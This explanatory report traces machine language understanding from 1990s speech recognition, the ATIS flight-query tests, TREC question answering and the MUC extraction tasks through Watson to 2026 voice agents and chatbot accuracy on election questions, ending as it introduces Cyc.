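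Progress over the next few years was as slow as Levinson had expected. According to ISIP, the best system in an April 1995 test on telephone conversations between strangers had an error rate of 43 per cent. In autumn 1997 six laboratories had error rates of 35 to 43 per cent on newer recordings of that kind, and 54 to 58 per cent on calls between friends and relatives. Three teams at a 1996 summer workshop tried new models of pronunciation, speaking style and grammar, and each reduced the error rate by about one percentage point.

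### Telephone speech in 2016 and 2017

Twenty years later, machines came close to people on telephone calls. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, tested Microsoft's recogniser on a standard set of calls from 2000. They could not trace the source of Lippmann's 4 per cent human error rate, so they measured human performance themselves. They included the recordings in the weekly work of a commercial transcription firm without telling it, and as usual one person transcribed them and a second corrected the transcript. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, measured human performance more carefully at IBM. Three transcribers each worked on the calls, spending 12 to 14 minutes on every minute of speech, and a fourth, senior transcriber checked their work.

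| | Strangers, set topic | Friends and family |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Transcribers, Microsoft's test | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's recogniser | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Best transcriber, IBM's test | 5.1% | 6.8% |

On calls between strangers, the error rates of machines and people were within half a percentage point of each other. Saon and colleagues warned that 36 of the 40 speakers in that test also appeared in the training recordings, which helped the machines. On calls between friends and family, the best human transcriber was far more accurate than either machine. Microsoft's researchers acknowledged in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) that human accuracy varies with how carefully the transcribers work.

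The optimists were right about the design of these systems. Microsoft's recogniser still used states for the parts of phonemes, a dictionary, a model based on counts of short runs of words, and a search for the most probable sentence. Neural networks now scored the sounds, and further networks rescored the best candidate sentences. Xiong and colleagues noted that the basic structures of these networks had been known for a long time. The result did not need the revolution Levinson had called for, since nobody had made meaning the starting point. He was right that progress would be slow, although this result, on one test, came about twenty years earlier than he forecast.

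The old design has since largely disappeared. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) describes the current approach, in which one neural network turns sound directly into words. It also gives error rates of 20 to 30 per cent for the best systems of 2005. Recognisers now train on far more speech. The two at the 1996 workshop learned from 60 and 140 hours, IBM's in 2017 from about 2,000, and Parakeet, a current model from the chip company NVIDIA, from about 120,000. These networks still learn from transcripts, but a large one picks up a good deal of general knowledge about language as a by-product. That is closer to what Levinson wanted than the trigram was.

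### Accuracy in 2026

The main public comparison of automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems is the Open ASR Leaderboard, which covered 86 systems and 12 collections of recordings when Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025). The best systems now have an average error rate of about 4.4 per cent, with about 2 per cent on read speech and 5 to 12 per cent on spontaneous speech. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports that a Chinese model scored 1.7 per cent on a separate index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

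Some machines now recognise speech in noise better than people do, the reverse of what Lippmann found. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) played 20 people recordings in which the noise had between a tenth and nearly twice the power of the speech. The listeners got 85.6 per cent of the words right, Parakeet 95.0 per cent and a version of OpenAI's Whisper 94.1 per cent. QuartzNet, a much smaller and older recogniser, got only 58.2 per cent, so the result depends heavily on the model and on how much noisy speech it learned from. That may explain why *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports the opposite, with a recogniser whose error rate exceeded 80 per cent in heavy noise.

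Recognising speech is harder when several people talk at once. In the same 2025 study, nine listeners could follow one voice among others 92 per cent of the time, while the recogniser's transcripts mixed pieces of different speakers or were gibberish. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) reports the same weakness in larger tests on meetings, where seven current recognisers had error rates of 30 to 39 per cent on clean recordings and 36 to 50 per cent on noisy ones. For six of the seven, at least 70 per cent of the errors were omitted words.

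Accent also affects how well machines recognise speech. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) tested open models that have error rates of 2 to 3 per cent on a standard collection of read English. On English spoken with a Nepali accent, the best of them had an error rate of about 38 per cent.

Models of the Whisper family sometimes write text that nobody spoke when a recording is very noisy or silent, a fault that distant microphones bring out. The added words count as errors, so the error rate can exceed 100 per cent, as *FFASR* (2026) reports for the worst conditions. Lippmann's complaint that recognisers turned noise into well-formed sentences still applies to some of them.

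Systems with nearly equal scores in one test can differ widely in another. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven services and models on dictation. In a quiet room, Zoom's recogniser made 7.4 per cent errors and one of OpenAI's made 7.3 per cent. When the speaker whispered, Zoom's error rate rose to 34.7 per cent, mainly because it left out 28 per cent of the words, while OpenAI's rose to 8.8 per cent. One person recorded all the English messages, but recordings of 107 other speakers showed a similar split, with four systems losing 7 to 31 per cent of whispered words and six losing under 2 per cent. Errors can also come from processing the audio before it reaches the recogniser. Whisper's error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1 to 51.4 per cent when the researchers first passed the audio through a filter that discards apparent silence.

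The word error rate also gives every word equal weight. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, tested recognisers on 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 exact values such as phone numbers, file paths and sums of money. Whisper and Parakeet both had word error rates of about 10 per cent, but Whisper transcribed 87 per cent of the values correctly and Parakeet 79 per cent. One wrong digit makes a phone number useless but adds no more to the error rate than a missing "the". A program that acts on a request needs the exact values as well as an understanding of what the speaker wants.

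## Spoken questions: asking a computer about flights

From 1990 to 1994 the US defence research agency ARPA (now DARPA) ran tests in which people asked a computer spoken questions about air travel and it had to look up the answers. Programs could already answer questions typed in English, if people kept to one small subject. In the spoken tests, a program could recognise every word correctly and still misunderstand the request.

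### Toy blocks and moon rocks

Around 1970 Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT. It controlled a simulated robot hand that moved toy blocks on a table, and people typed to it in ordinary English. A user could tell it to find a block larger than the one in its hand and put it in the box, and could ask when or why it had picked something up. SHRDLU could answer because it kept a record of its actions and plans. It also accepted new facts, such as "I like blocks which are not red", and used them in later answers.

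SHRDLU checked meaning while it was still working out the grammar. In "He gave the boy plants to water", a parser that uses only grammar may take "boy plants" as a unit, like "house plants". Winograd pointed out that people are never confused by that reading because it makes no sense, and he designed the program to discard senseless readings immediately. This worked because every question concerned the blocks, the hand or the conversation so far, and the program had a complete description of all three. It had no facts about what a block cost or why a child might want one.

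LUNAR worked with real data, NASA's chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 rocks. NASA wanted geologists to be able to question the data without learning a programming language. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) explains that a geologist could type "What is the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks?" without knowing that the database listed aluminium as AL203 and those rocks as TYPEAS. LUNAR turned the question into a small program, which searched a table of 13,000 entries. LUNAR's dictionary had about 3,500 words.

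At a 1971 demonstration, LUNAR answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly. Another 12 per cent failed through clerical slips, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and 10 per cent because of serious problems with grammar or meaning. The organisers had left out comparisons, which LUNAR could not yet handle, and questions that were not about the data. Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI* gives the total as 111 questions and reports that the program did much worse with people who were not geologists. This was probably because geologists asked for the sort of thing the table contained.

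Woods had started with flights, interpreting questions such as "Is there a flight to Washington before 8:00 A.M.?" in his 1967 thesis. He had no database to search and assumed one like the Official Airline Guide, from which ARPA's researchers later took their data.

### One request, from sound to answer

The ARPA task was called the Air Travel Information System, or ATIS. Hemphill, Godfrey and Doddington's *The ATIS Spoken Language Systems Pilot Corpus* described the first ATIS recordings as the first full-scale attempt to collect material for testing speech and language understanding together. Volunteers received a travel problem, such as fitting job interviews in two cities into three days, and solved it by talking to the computer.

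Suppose a volunteer says, "Show me the morning flights from Boston to Denver." A typical program went through these steps:

1. A speech recogniser turns the sound into words.
2. A parser picks out the phrases that matter: "flights", "morning", "from Boston" and "to Denver".
3. The program enters them in a frame, a form with named blanks called slots. Here *show* is flights, *origin* is Boston, *destination* is Denver and *departure time* is morning. Researchers call this step slot filling.
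4. Another routine turns the frame into a database query. In simplified form it reads: select flights where origin = Boston and destination = Denver and departure < 12:00.
5. The database returns the matching rows, and the program displays them.

"Morning" has no exact meaning in ordinary speech, so the organisers wrote a rule book, the Principles of Interpretation, that settled how to read vague expressions.

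If the recogniser writes "Austin" for "Boston", the volunteer gets a list of the wrong flights even though every later step works correctly. If it drops "the", the slots don't change.

### Hesitations and follow-ups

People talking to a computer don't always speak in finished sentences. In *Expanding the Scope of the ATIS Task*, Dahl, Bates and colleagues quote a volunteer who asked for a flight "from milwaukee to den- to denver colorado please with ground transportation". The volunteer then repeated the request without the stumble and asked about ground transport separately.

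Parsers that had to account for every word broke down on such speech. *Conversational Interfaces* (Zue and Glass, 2000) describes how most groups therefore let their programs pick out the phrases they could analyse and skip the rest. The stumble over Denver then does no harm, but skipping words can also change the meaning. In "flights that don't stop in Dallas", a program that catches only "stop in Dallas" will look for the flights the caller wants to avoid.

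Follow-up questions leave out whatever the earlier ones made clear, which linguists call ellipsis. If the volunteer now asks, "What about Tuesday?", the words fill only one slot:

| Slot | First request | "What about Tuesday?" alone | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Boston | empty | Boston |
| Destination | Denver | empty | Denver |
| Departure time | morning | empty | morning |
| Day | empty | Tuesday | Tuesday |
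| Airline | empty | empty | empty |

Miller, Stallard and colleagues, in *A Fully Statistical Approach to Natural Language Interfaces*, had a program learn which slots to carry over. Their system at the research company BBN kept several candidate readings at each stage and chose the one that gave the highest value of

P(M_D | H, M_S) × P(M_S, T) × P(W | T)

W is the words, T is the parse, M_S is the meaning of the sentence on its own, H is the history of earlier frames, and M_D is the meaning in context. The first factor deals with the follow-up, and the last two deal with the sentence by itself. For each slot that was filled before and is empty now, the program estimates the probability that the old value still applies. If, to invent some figures, these probabilities are 0.98 for the origin, 0.97 for the destination and 0.7 for the morning, the probability of keeping all three is 0.67, and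 the probability of keeping the cities but dropping the morning is 0.29.

If the volunteer next says "Show me return flights from Denver to Boston", Tuesday probably no longer applies. People infer this from knowing that travellers usually return on another day, not from the grammar. The program could learn the effect of that knowledge only from flight conversations in which somebody had marked the intended meaning. It had 23 slots, each with its own learned procedure for deciding whether an earlier value still applied. It ignored pronouns, which rarely mattered in questions about flights.

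### Sorting and scoring the questions

Annotators at the research institute SRI sorted the recordings into three classes:

- **Class A** questions can be interpreted on their own, such as a request for all flights from Cleveland to Dallas.
- **Class D** questions depend on earlier ones, such as a request for "the flights that leave before noon".
- **Class X** covers everything that could not be scored against the database.

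In the December 1993 test, 46 per cent of the recordings were in class A and 34 per cent in class D, according to Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*. The remaining fifth did not count towards the understanding scores. About a third had been left out a year earlier, and Pallett and colleagues thought the rule book's growing coverage might explain part of the drop.

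Researchers had no agreed notation for the meaning of a sentence, so they checked programs' answers instead. Annotators prepared a minimal and a maximal correct answer for each question. A program's answer had to include everything in the minimal one and nothing outside the maximal one. Without the upper limit, a program could have scored well by printing everything the database held about each flight.

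Until 1993, the penalty for a wrong answer was twice that for "no answer". If a program's answer had probability p of being right, the expected penalty was 2(1 − p) for answering and 1 for declining, so answering was better only when p was above one half. The 1993 test made the two penalties equal. The expected penalty for answering was then 1 − p, which is never more than 1, and the programs almost stopped declining to answer, though a traveller might well have preferred the old rule.

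### The last test

The final test, in December 1994, used 981 utterances from 24 speakers, recorded at five sites. LDC's *ARPA SLS Multi-site ATIS3 Data December 1994 Benchmark Test Material* (1995) lists separate tests for turning speech into words, answering questions from an exact transcript, and answering them directly from speech. Participants then had a week to contest the official transcripts and answers, and some recordings ended up with more than one correct transcript.

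The best word error rate was 2.3 per cent, and 15.2 per cent of sentences contained at least one wrong word. The table gives the lowest error rates for understanding, which is the share of scorable questions not answered correctly. The 1993 figures come from Pallett and colleagues and the 1994 figures from Zue and Glass.

| Test and class of question | From an exact transcript | From speech |
|---|---|---|
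| 1993, self-contained (A) | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| 1993, dependent on earlier questions (D) | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| 1993, A and D together | 9.3% | 13.2% |
| 1994, A and D together | 5.9% | 8.9% |

In 1994 speech recognition mistakes added only three percentage points to the error rate. Two-thirds of the errors on spoken questions would apparently have occurred even with perfect transcripts. Far more sentences contained a wrong word than got a wrong answer, so many of the recogniser's mistakes must have been in words that filled no slot.

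Machines of the same period got 43 per cent of the words wrong in telephone conversations. ATIS speech was also spontaneous, but the volunteers wore good microphones and their wording was easy to predict. *A Data-Driven Spoken Language Understanding System*, by He and Young, later reported a perplexity of about 16 on the ATIS test questions, at most a fifth of the figure for telephone conversation. It also reports that the 1994 entries' error rates on self-contained spoken questions ranged from 6.5 to 44.9 per cent.

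### Why the method did not carry over

Every scorable request came down to choosing rows and columns from the same database tables, so a few dozen slots could cover them. A traveller might reasonably ask "Which airline is least likely to lose my bags?", but no column contained the answer, so the question would have gone into class X. A program that took questions on any subject would have needed another source of answers, such as newspaper text.

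Dahl and colleagues report no serious difficulties after the organisers expanded the database from 11 cities and 765 flights to 46 cities and 23,457 flights. A change of subject is harder because it brings new kinds of question, which extra flights do not, as well as new words and new ways of asking.

Groups at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and SRI had written rules by hand to link phrases to slots. *A Learning Approach to Natural Language Understanding* calls refining such rules "an endless job" even within a narrow subject, since each new batch of examples can require more rules, and says that little of the work could be reused for a new application. Woods had shown that some reuse was possible by deliberately trying his question interpreter on a second database not designed for it. The interpreter worked, but somebody still had to supply the vocabulary and define each word in terms of the new tables.

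Programs that learned from examples needed data instead of rules. The ATIS groups collected nearly 25,000 utterances in about four years, and annotators had to work out the correct answers for the ones used in scoring. The BBN program learned from about 4,000 ATIS sentences and had an error rate of 21.6 per cent on the 1994 material, much worse than the best systems. He and Young reduced the labour by training their system on questions paired with database queries, so nobody had to mark up the grammar. Their system had an error rate of 12.6 per cent on self-contained spoken questions, but it still needed thousands of flight questions for which annotators had already written queries.

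Volunteers solving invented problems also differ from the public. MIT's weather service, JUPITER, had a word error rate of about 10 per cent on speech collected in the laboratory. The rate more than tripled in the first week after MIT opened the service to callers on a free telephone number, and it took many months of real calls to bring it down again. Some commercial services avoided the difficulty by controlling the conversation with prompts such as "Please say just the departure city". Callers to one Italian train timetable service averaged 1.6 words at a time, compared with 8 for people booking flights with a human agent.

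ATIS stayed in use as a test for decades. Tur, Hakkani-Tür and Heck note in *What's Left to Be Understood in ATIS?* that by 2010 machine-learning systems had error rates below 5 per cent both on filling its slots and on identifying what the speaker wanted.

### Voice assistants in 2026

Current assistants rely on large language models trained on enormous amounts of general text. A developer describes in words the available operations, such as finding or changing a booking, and the model chooses one and fills in the details. This is still a kind of slot filling, but the developer does not have to collect thousands of labelled questions for each new subject. The assistant can also change records, whereas an ATIS program only looked things up.

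Some tests still check the result against a database, as ATIS did. One uses 278 customer-service calls about airlines, shops and telephone accounts, with a simulated caller. According to *Jarvis* (2026), a call counts as solved only if the database ends in the right state and the agent has taken the required actions. *τ-Voice* (2026), which introduced the test, reports that the best voice agent completed 51 per cent of the tasks with clean sound, close to the 54 per cent that GPT-4.1, an older text model, managed in writing. With background noise, varied accents and natural interruptions, the figure fell to 38 per cent. Under those conditions, voice agents kept only 30 to 45 per cent of the ability of the strongest text models. For most agents, more of the loss came from the switch from text to clean speech than from the noise, accents and interruptions. The ATIS comparison had shown a much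 smaller loss, but it covered single look-ups rather than whole calls.

Newer systems struggled with a harder set of simulated calls in *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026). They completed between 17.3 and 44.7 per cent of the calls, and 29.1 per cent overall. The typical system passed 45 of the 100 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so one successful call is weak evidence that a system is reliable. Background television was especially damaging. Nine systems completed fewer than 5 per cent of the calls with a television playing, and some agents answered the broadcast as if the caller had spoken.

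Other tests don't rely on a single database. In *Talk2Agent* (2026), people read aloud 411 tasks, including file names and symbols, for agents that operate ordinary computer software. The score records whether the agent finished the task, so it doesn't distinguish mishearing from the agent's own failures, as the study acknowledges. ATIS distinguished them by using a separate transcript test.

A lookup can go wrong even when the words are clear. Among the three tasks that no system completed in *VAmoS Part Deux*, agents checked an account tool that covers only overdue bills and told the caller the zero it returned, without checking a separate tool for payment arrangements. These agents had to work out during the call where to find the answer, whereas the designers of ATIS had decided beforehand which table answered which question.

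## Written questions: finding answers in newspaper text

In 1999, Ellen Voorhees of NIST ran the first large test of question answering on any subject, at the agency's eighth Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-8). Programs had to find each answer somewhere in about 528,000 documents, most of them newspaper and news-agency articles, rather than in a database with a known set of columns, as in ATIS.

Twenty groups took part and received 200 questions, two of which the organisers later dropped. The questions included "How many calories are there in a Big Mac?" and "Who was the first American in space?" For each question a program could return five pieces of text, in order of preference. One version of the test limited each piece to 250 characters, about the length of a short paragraph, and the other to 50, or roughly eight words. People read every answer and decided whether it was right.

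### Scoring by rank

Each question's score was 1 divided by the rank of the first right answer, or zero if all five answers were wrong. The table shows this calculation for three of the questions, using invented ranks.

| Question | Rank of first right answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How many calories are there in a Big Mac? | 1 | 1 |
| Who was the first American in space? | 3 | 1/3 |
| Who is the voice of Miss Piggy? | none of the five | 0 |

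The program's overall score is the average, (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or 0.44. Researchers call this the mean reciprocal rank.

The software company Cymfony did best on 50-byte answers, with an average score of 0.66. Its program found a right answer to 144 of the 198 questions, or 73 per cent. To score that high, it must have ranked a right answer first for at least four in five of those. Southern Methodist University scored 0.555 and the third-placed group only 0.356. Xerox's program, described in NIST's *Proceedings*, found 45 per cent of the answers at this length.

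Long answers were much easier. According to NIST's *Overview* of the test, fairly simple "bag-of-words" programs, which ignore the order of the words in a passage, were good enough for 250-byte answers but not for 50-byte ones. A 250-byte passage often contains several names and dates, and the program only had to find a passage that included the answer, because the person marking the passage picked out the right one.

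### One question through a typical system

Suppose the question is "Who designed the Tay Bridge that collapsed in 1879?" The answer is Thomas Bouch, a Victorian railway engineer. A typical program of 1999 went through four steps:

1. It guesses the kind of answer from the question word. "Who" calls for a person, "when" for a date and "how tall" for a length.
2. It drops common words such as "the" and searches for passages that contain the rest: "designed", "Tay", "Bridge", "collapsed" and "1879". Rare words count for more, because they narrow the search further.
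3. It marks the names, dates and quantities in those passages and keeps the ones of the right kind.
4. It ranks these candidates, mainly by how many of the question's words occur near them, and returns the text around the best five.

In this invented example, "Tay" is worth 5 points, "collapsed" and "1879" are worth 3 each, and "designed" and "Bridge" 2 each.

| Passage | Candidate | Points |
|---|---|---|
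| Thomas Bouch designed the Tay Bridge, which collapsed in 1879. | Thomas Bouch | 15 |
| William McGonagall wrote a poem about the Tay Bridge, which collapsed in 1879. | William McGonagall | 13 |
| Thomas Bouch was knighted in June 1879. Six months later the bridge that had earned him the honour fell into the Tay. | Thomas Bouch | 10 |
| The engineer of the doomed railway crossing at Dundee was Thomas Bouch. | Thomas Bouch | 0 |

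If the collection contains the first passage, the program is right. Without it, the program names the poet.

The last passage answers the question but contains none of the five search words, so step 2 never fetches it. Adding "engineer" and "crossing" to the search would help here, but it would also fetch passages about every other engineer and crossing.

The third passage requires inference. A reader has to see that "him" is Bouch, work out that six months after June 1879 is still 1879, understand that "fell into the Tay" means the bridge collapsed, and know that people receive knighthoods for designing bridges rather than for riding over them. Writers usually leave out facts like the last one because everybody knows them.

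Question words were also less reliable guides than step 1 suggests. "Who" nearly always asks for a person or an organisation, but "what" can ask for any kind of thing, as in "What river…" or "What airline…". To answer a question about a river, a program needs a list of rivers or some way of telling that a name belongs to one. Xerox reported that its system was clearly weak on these questions.

### Filling in forms from news reports

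Step 3 drew on techniques from the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), which ran from 1987 to 1998. Grishman and Sundheim explain in *Message Understanding Conference* that a US Navy laboratory started the series to encourage research on the automatic analysis of military messages. Each group built a program from sample texts, then ran it unchanged on new ones. From 1989 the task was to find every event of a given kind and fill in a form about it, much as ATIS programs filled slots from a traveller's request. The MUC texts, however, were written for human readers by people who had no form in mind.

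In 1995 the events were changes of senior executives. One article described a new way of working at McCann, an advertising agency, and went on to say that "Peter Kim was hired from WPP Group's J. Walter Thompson last September". In simplified form, the right entries were:

| Slot | Right entry | Where the program must find it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Peter Kim | the sentence about Kim |
| Post | vice chairman, chief strategy officer, world-wide | the sentence about Kim |
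| Arriving or leaving | arriving | "hired" |
| Previous employer | J. Walter Thompson | "hired from" |
| Company | McCann | the sentence before |

Kim's own sentence names two companies, and neither of them is the one that hired him. People fill the gap without noticing it.

The organisers scored programs by recall, the share of the slots in the answer key that the program filled correctly, and precision, the share of its own entries that were correct. If the key has 10 filled slots and a program fills 8, of which 6 are right, recall is 60 per cent and precision 75 per cent. The F-measure combines them as

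F = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

which gives 67 per cent here. A program that fills in only what it is sure of gets high precision and low recall, and the formula penalises that.

Nancy Chinchor tabulated the results by the level that every program stayed below:

| Year | Events | Event forms | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | terrorist attacks | 56% | not tested |
| 1993 | joint ventures, in English | 53% | not tested |
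| 1995 | changes of executives | 57% | 97% |
| 1998 | rocket launches | 51% | 94% |

Finding names was close to solved, at least in the Wall Street Journal articles used in 1995. Scores for filling in event forms stayed at their earlier level, though they are not strictly comparable because the subject and the time allowed had both changed. Most groups had worked for six months on the 1993 forms but had about four weeks in 1995, so they matched the earlier accuracy in much less time.

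Grishman and Sundheim noticed that most programs scored within a narrow range, and suspected that they were all solving the same easy cases and failing on the same hard ones. The scores may have been low partly because errors accumulate over several steps. To fill one slot, a program may have to recognise the event, find the name, connect the two, and notice that a later paragraph is about the same event. If each step independently succeeds 87 per cent of the time, all four succeed only 57 per cent of the time.

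Programs struggled to work out which names, descriptions and pronouns referred to the same thing. In a separate 1995 task that tested this, none reached 63 per cent recall or 72 per cent precision. In the task of compiling one entry for each person or organisation, the best program found only 38 per cent of descriptions such as "a distributor of kumquats".

### Why copying a passage is not understanding it

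By 1993 the organisers of MUC worried that programs relied mainly on matching local patterns of words. They planned three tests of "deeper understanding" for the 1995 conference: choosing the right sense of each word, identifying the grammatical relations in each sentence, and linking mentions of the same thing. When volunteers tried to mark up a newspaper by hand, they couldn't apply the dictionary's fine distinctions consistently, and almost every unusual construction raised a new question about grammar. Only the linking task survived, and its rules caused problems too. Grishman and Sundheim wrote that they should have expected this, since philosophers had been arguing about reference for centuries. When people can't agree on the right analysis, it is much easier to test whether a program has filled slots correctly than whether it understands the text.

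The survey *Information Extraction, Automatic* puts the work that grew out of these conferences under the heading "Language Computation Without Understanding", which also fairly describes the TREC programs. The Tay Bridge example shows why if we add one more passage: "William Barlow designed the Tay Bridge that replaced the one which collapsed in 1879." This is true, and it contains all five search words, so it scores 15 points, the same as the sentence about Bouch. The program then has no good basis for choosing between the two men, but it gets full marks if it happens to return Bouch.

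A person who had read both sentences could also say which man's bridge was still standing in 1890, but the program could not. It had only counted matching words and found a name nearby, without working out that there had been two bridges, one after the other.

TREC-8 could not detect this difference, and it was easier in other ways too. Every question had an answer somewhere in the collection, so a program never had to recognise that the documents didn't contain one. A right answer earned full credit even if the document it came from didn't support it. People wrote many of the questions while looking at the documents, so the questions tended to repeat the documents' wording.

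Voorhees dealt with these points one at a time. In 2000 the questions came largely from the logs of an encyclopaedia and a search engine, and people marked unsupported answers separately. The best program then answered about two-thirds of the questions in 50 bytes or less, somewhat fewer than Cymfony's 73 per cent. In 2001 some questions had no answer in the collection. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, objected more generally that laboratory evaluations of this sort made very strong assumptions. A TREC question came from no particular person and had no stated purpose, and the exchange ended once the program had answered.

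### Watson

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two of the most successful champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. Watson received the clues as text. It had no internet connection and worked from about 200 million stored pages.

IBM's researchers, who had regularly entered TREC, began by trying their TREC program on old quiz clues. It got only about 13 per cent right when it had to answer all of them. Quiz clues are long, indirect and full of puns, and they often don't make clear what kind of answer is expected. Watson therefore relied much less on guessing the answer type at the start. It produced a large number of candidates, searched again for evidence about each, and scored them with more than a hundred different techniques. It learned how much each score should count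 from past clues with known answers. It then estimated the chance that its best candidate was right, and pressed its buzzer only when that chance was high enough.

One clue, in the category "U.S. Cities", asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a hero of the Second World War and its second largest after a battle. The answer is Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway. Watson answered "Toronto", with low confidence and a bet of only $947. The answer had to fit several facts at once, but Watson added up evidence for each candidate without requiring the answer to fit the category.

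### From matching words to language models

Neural networks took over the reading part of the task in the following years. In 2016, researchers at Stanford published more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and by 2018 the best networks matched the set's exact answers more often than people did. But in 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang, also at Stanford, showed that much of this success still depended on surface resemblance between question and text. They added to each paragraph a sentence that looked like an answer to the question but was about something else. The average score of 16 programs fell from 75 to 36 per cent, while people's fell from 93 to 80.

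Large language models have mostly removed that weakness. They learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and a model predicts better if it treats "the engineer of the crossing" and "the man who designed the bridge" as nearly equivalent. A current model should have no difficulty with passages like the five about the Tay Bridge.

Language models also write their answers instead of copying them. A 1999 program could return the wrong name, but the name came from a real article. A language model can write a false sentence that appears in no source, because it has learned to produce plausible continuations of text. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that when experts tested chatbots on election questions in 2024, Meta's Llama 2 wrote that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state allows. Most of the testers judged about half of all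 the answers inaccurate.

Chatbots now usually search the web before answering such questions, much as systems in 1999 first fetched relevant text. The model reads the pages it finds, so its answer can be no more current than they are.

### Voting questions put to chatbots in 2026

Voting rules are a demanding test because they differ between states, change between elections and require precise answers. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services with questions taken from Google's search suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 per cent of October's answers on how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9 per cent could have led somebody to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required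 step. Across all the election questions, including those on candidates and policies, 5.1 per cent of answers contained a clear factual error.

Accuracy depended more on the service than on the question. Two of the seven services, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, made three quarters of the clear errors. On voting, about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gardner, who founded the nonprofit, argued that a system that can't get simple facts right should not be giving them out.

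Other tests in 2026 produced different figures, mainly because they used different questions and counted different faults. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found 29 per cent of answers to general questions in English incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but more than half of those were only incomplete or unclear. The rest, 12 per cent of all the answers, could have misled a voter, which is close to Gardner's 13.9 per cent. In two answers, Meta's Muse Spark gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections had at least one factual error.

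*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes more than 3,000 results from a longer task, in which The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and the chatbots failed to state the congressional district 48 per cent of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic had both advertised partnerships meant to give their chatbots reliable election information, but significant errors still appeared. Many of the errors came from inaccurate websites that appeared to have been written with the help of AI. A model that reads such a page correctly will still give the wrong answer, so it also has to judge which pages to trust. That problem hardly arose in TREC-8, because the organisers had chosen the documents.

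In Gardner's figures, chatbots refused to answer, returned an error message or gave no answer for 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. TREC-8 gave a program no points for declining to answer, the same as for a wrong answer. But a voter who gets no answer can still telephone the election office, while one who gets a wrong date may have no reason to.

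## Common sense: the attempt to write it down in Cyc

Many researchers thought machines failed at language, and partly at vision, because they lacked common-sense knowledge, the everyday facts about objects, people and events that speakers assume and rarely state. The largest test of that explanation was Cyc, a project the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to enter these facts by hand.

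### Sentences that grammar cannot settle

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, used a story about a boy named John who finds his lost toy box. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" had only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure for small children. Readers pick the enclosure, but to do so they need to know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, and that a thing fits only inside something bigger than itself.

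The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a program could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel thought this worked only for readers who already knew about the world. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but "pen" means a writing tool in the first and an enclosure in the second.

Some of Bar-Hillel's colleagues proposed giving the machine the missing facts. He replied that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People work out such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

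In 1972, Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, published a pair of sentences that differ in one word. The first is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The second has "advocated" instead of "feared".

Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen when the verb is "feared" and the demonstrators when it is "advocated". Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, spell out the knowledge involved. A council has a reason to refuse a permit if it fears violence, but rarely if the demonstrators fear it. It also has a reason to refuse if the demonstrators advocate violence, but not if the council itself does.

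### How Cyc stored facts and drew conclusions

Lenat had made his name with two programs that discovered things on their own. One worked in mathematics, and the other won a war-game tournament. According to Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), he concluded from them that a computer that doesn't know a lot can't learn a lot. He told WIRED in *CYC-O* (1994) that by about 1983 almost every branch of AI had stalled for the same reason, a lack of common sense. A consortium of American technology companies, formed out of fear of Japanese competition, supported Cyc for its first ten years.

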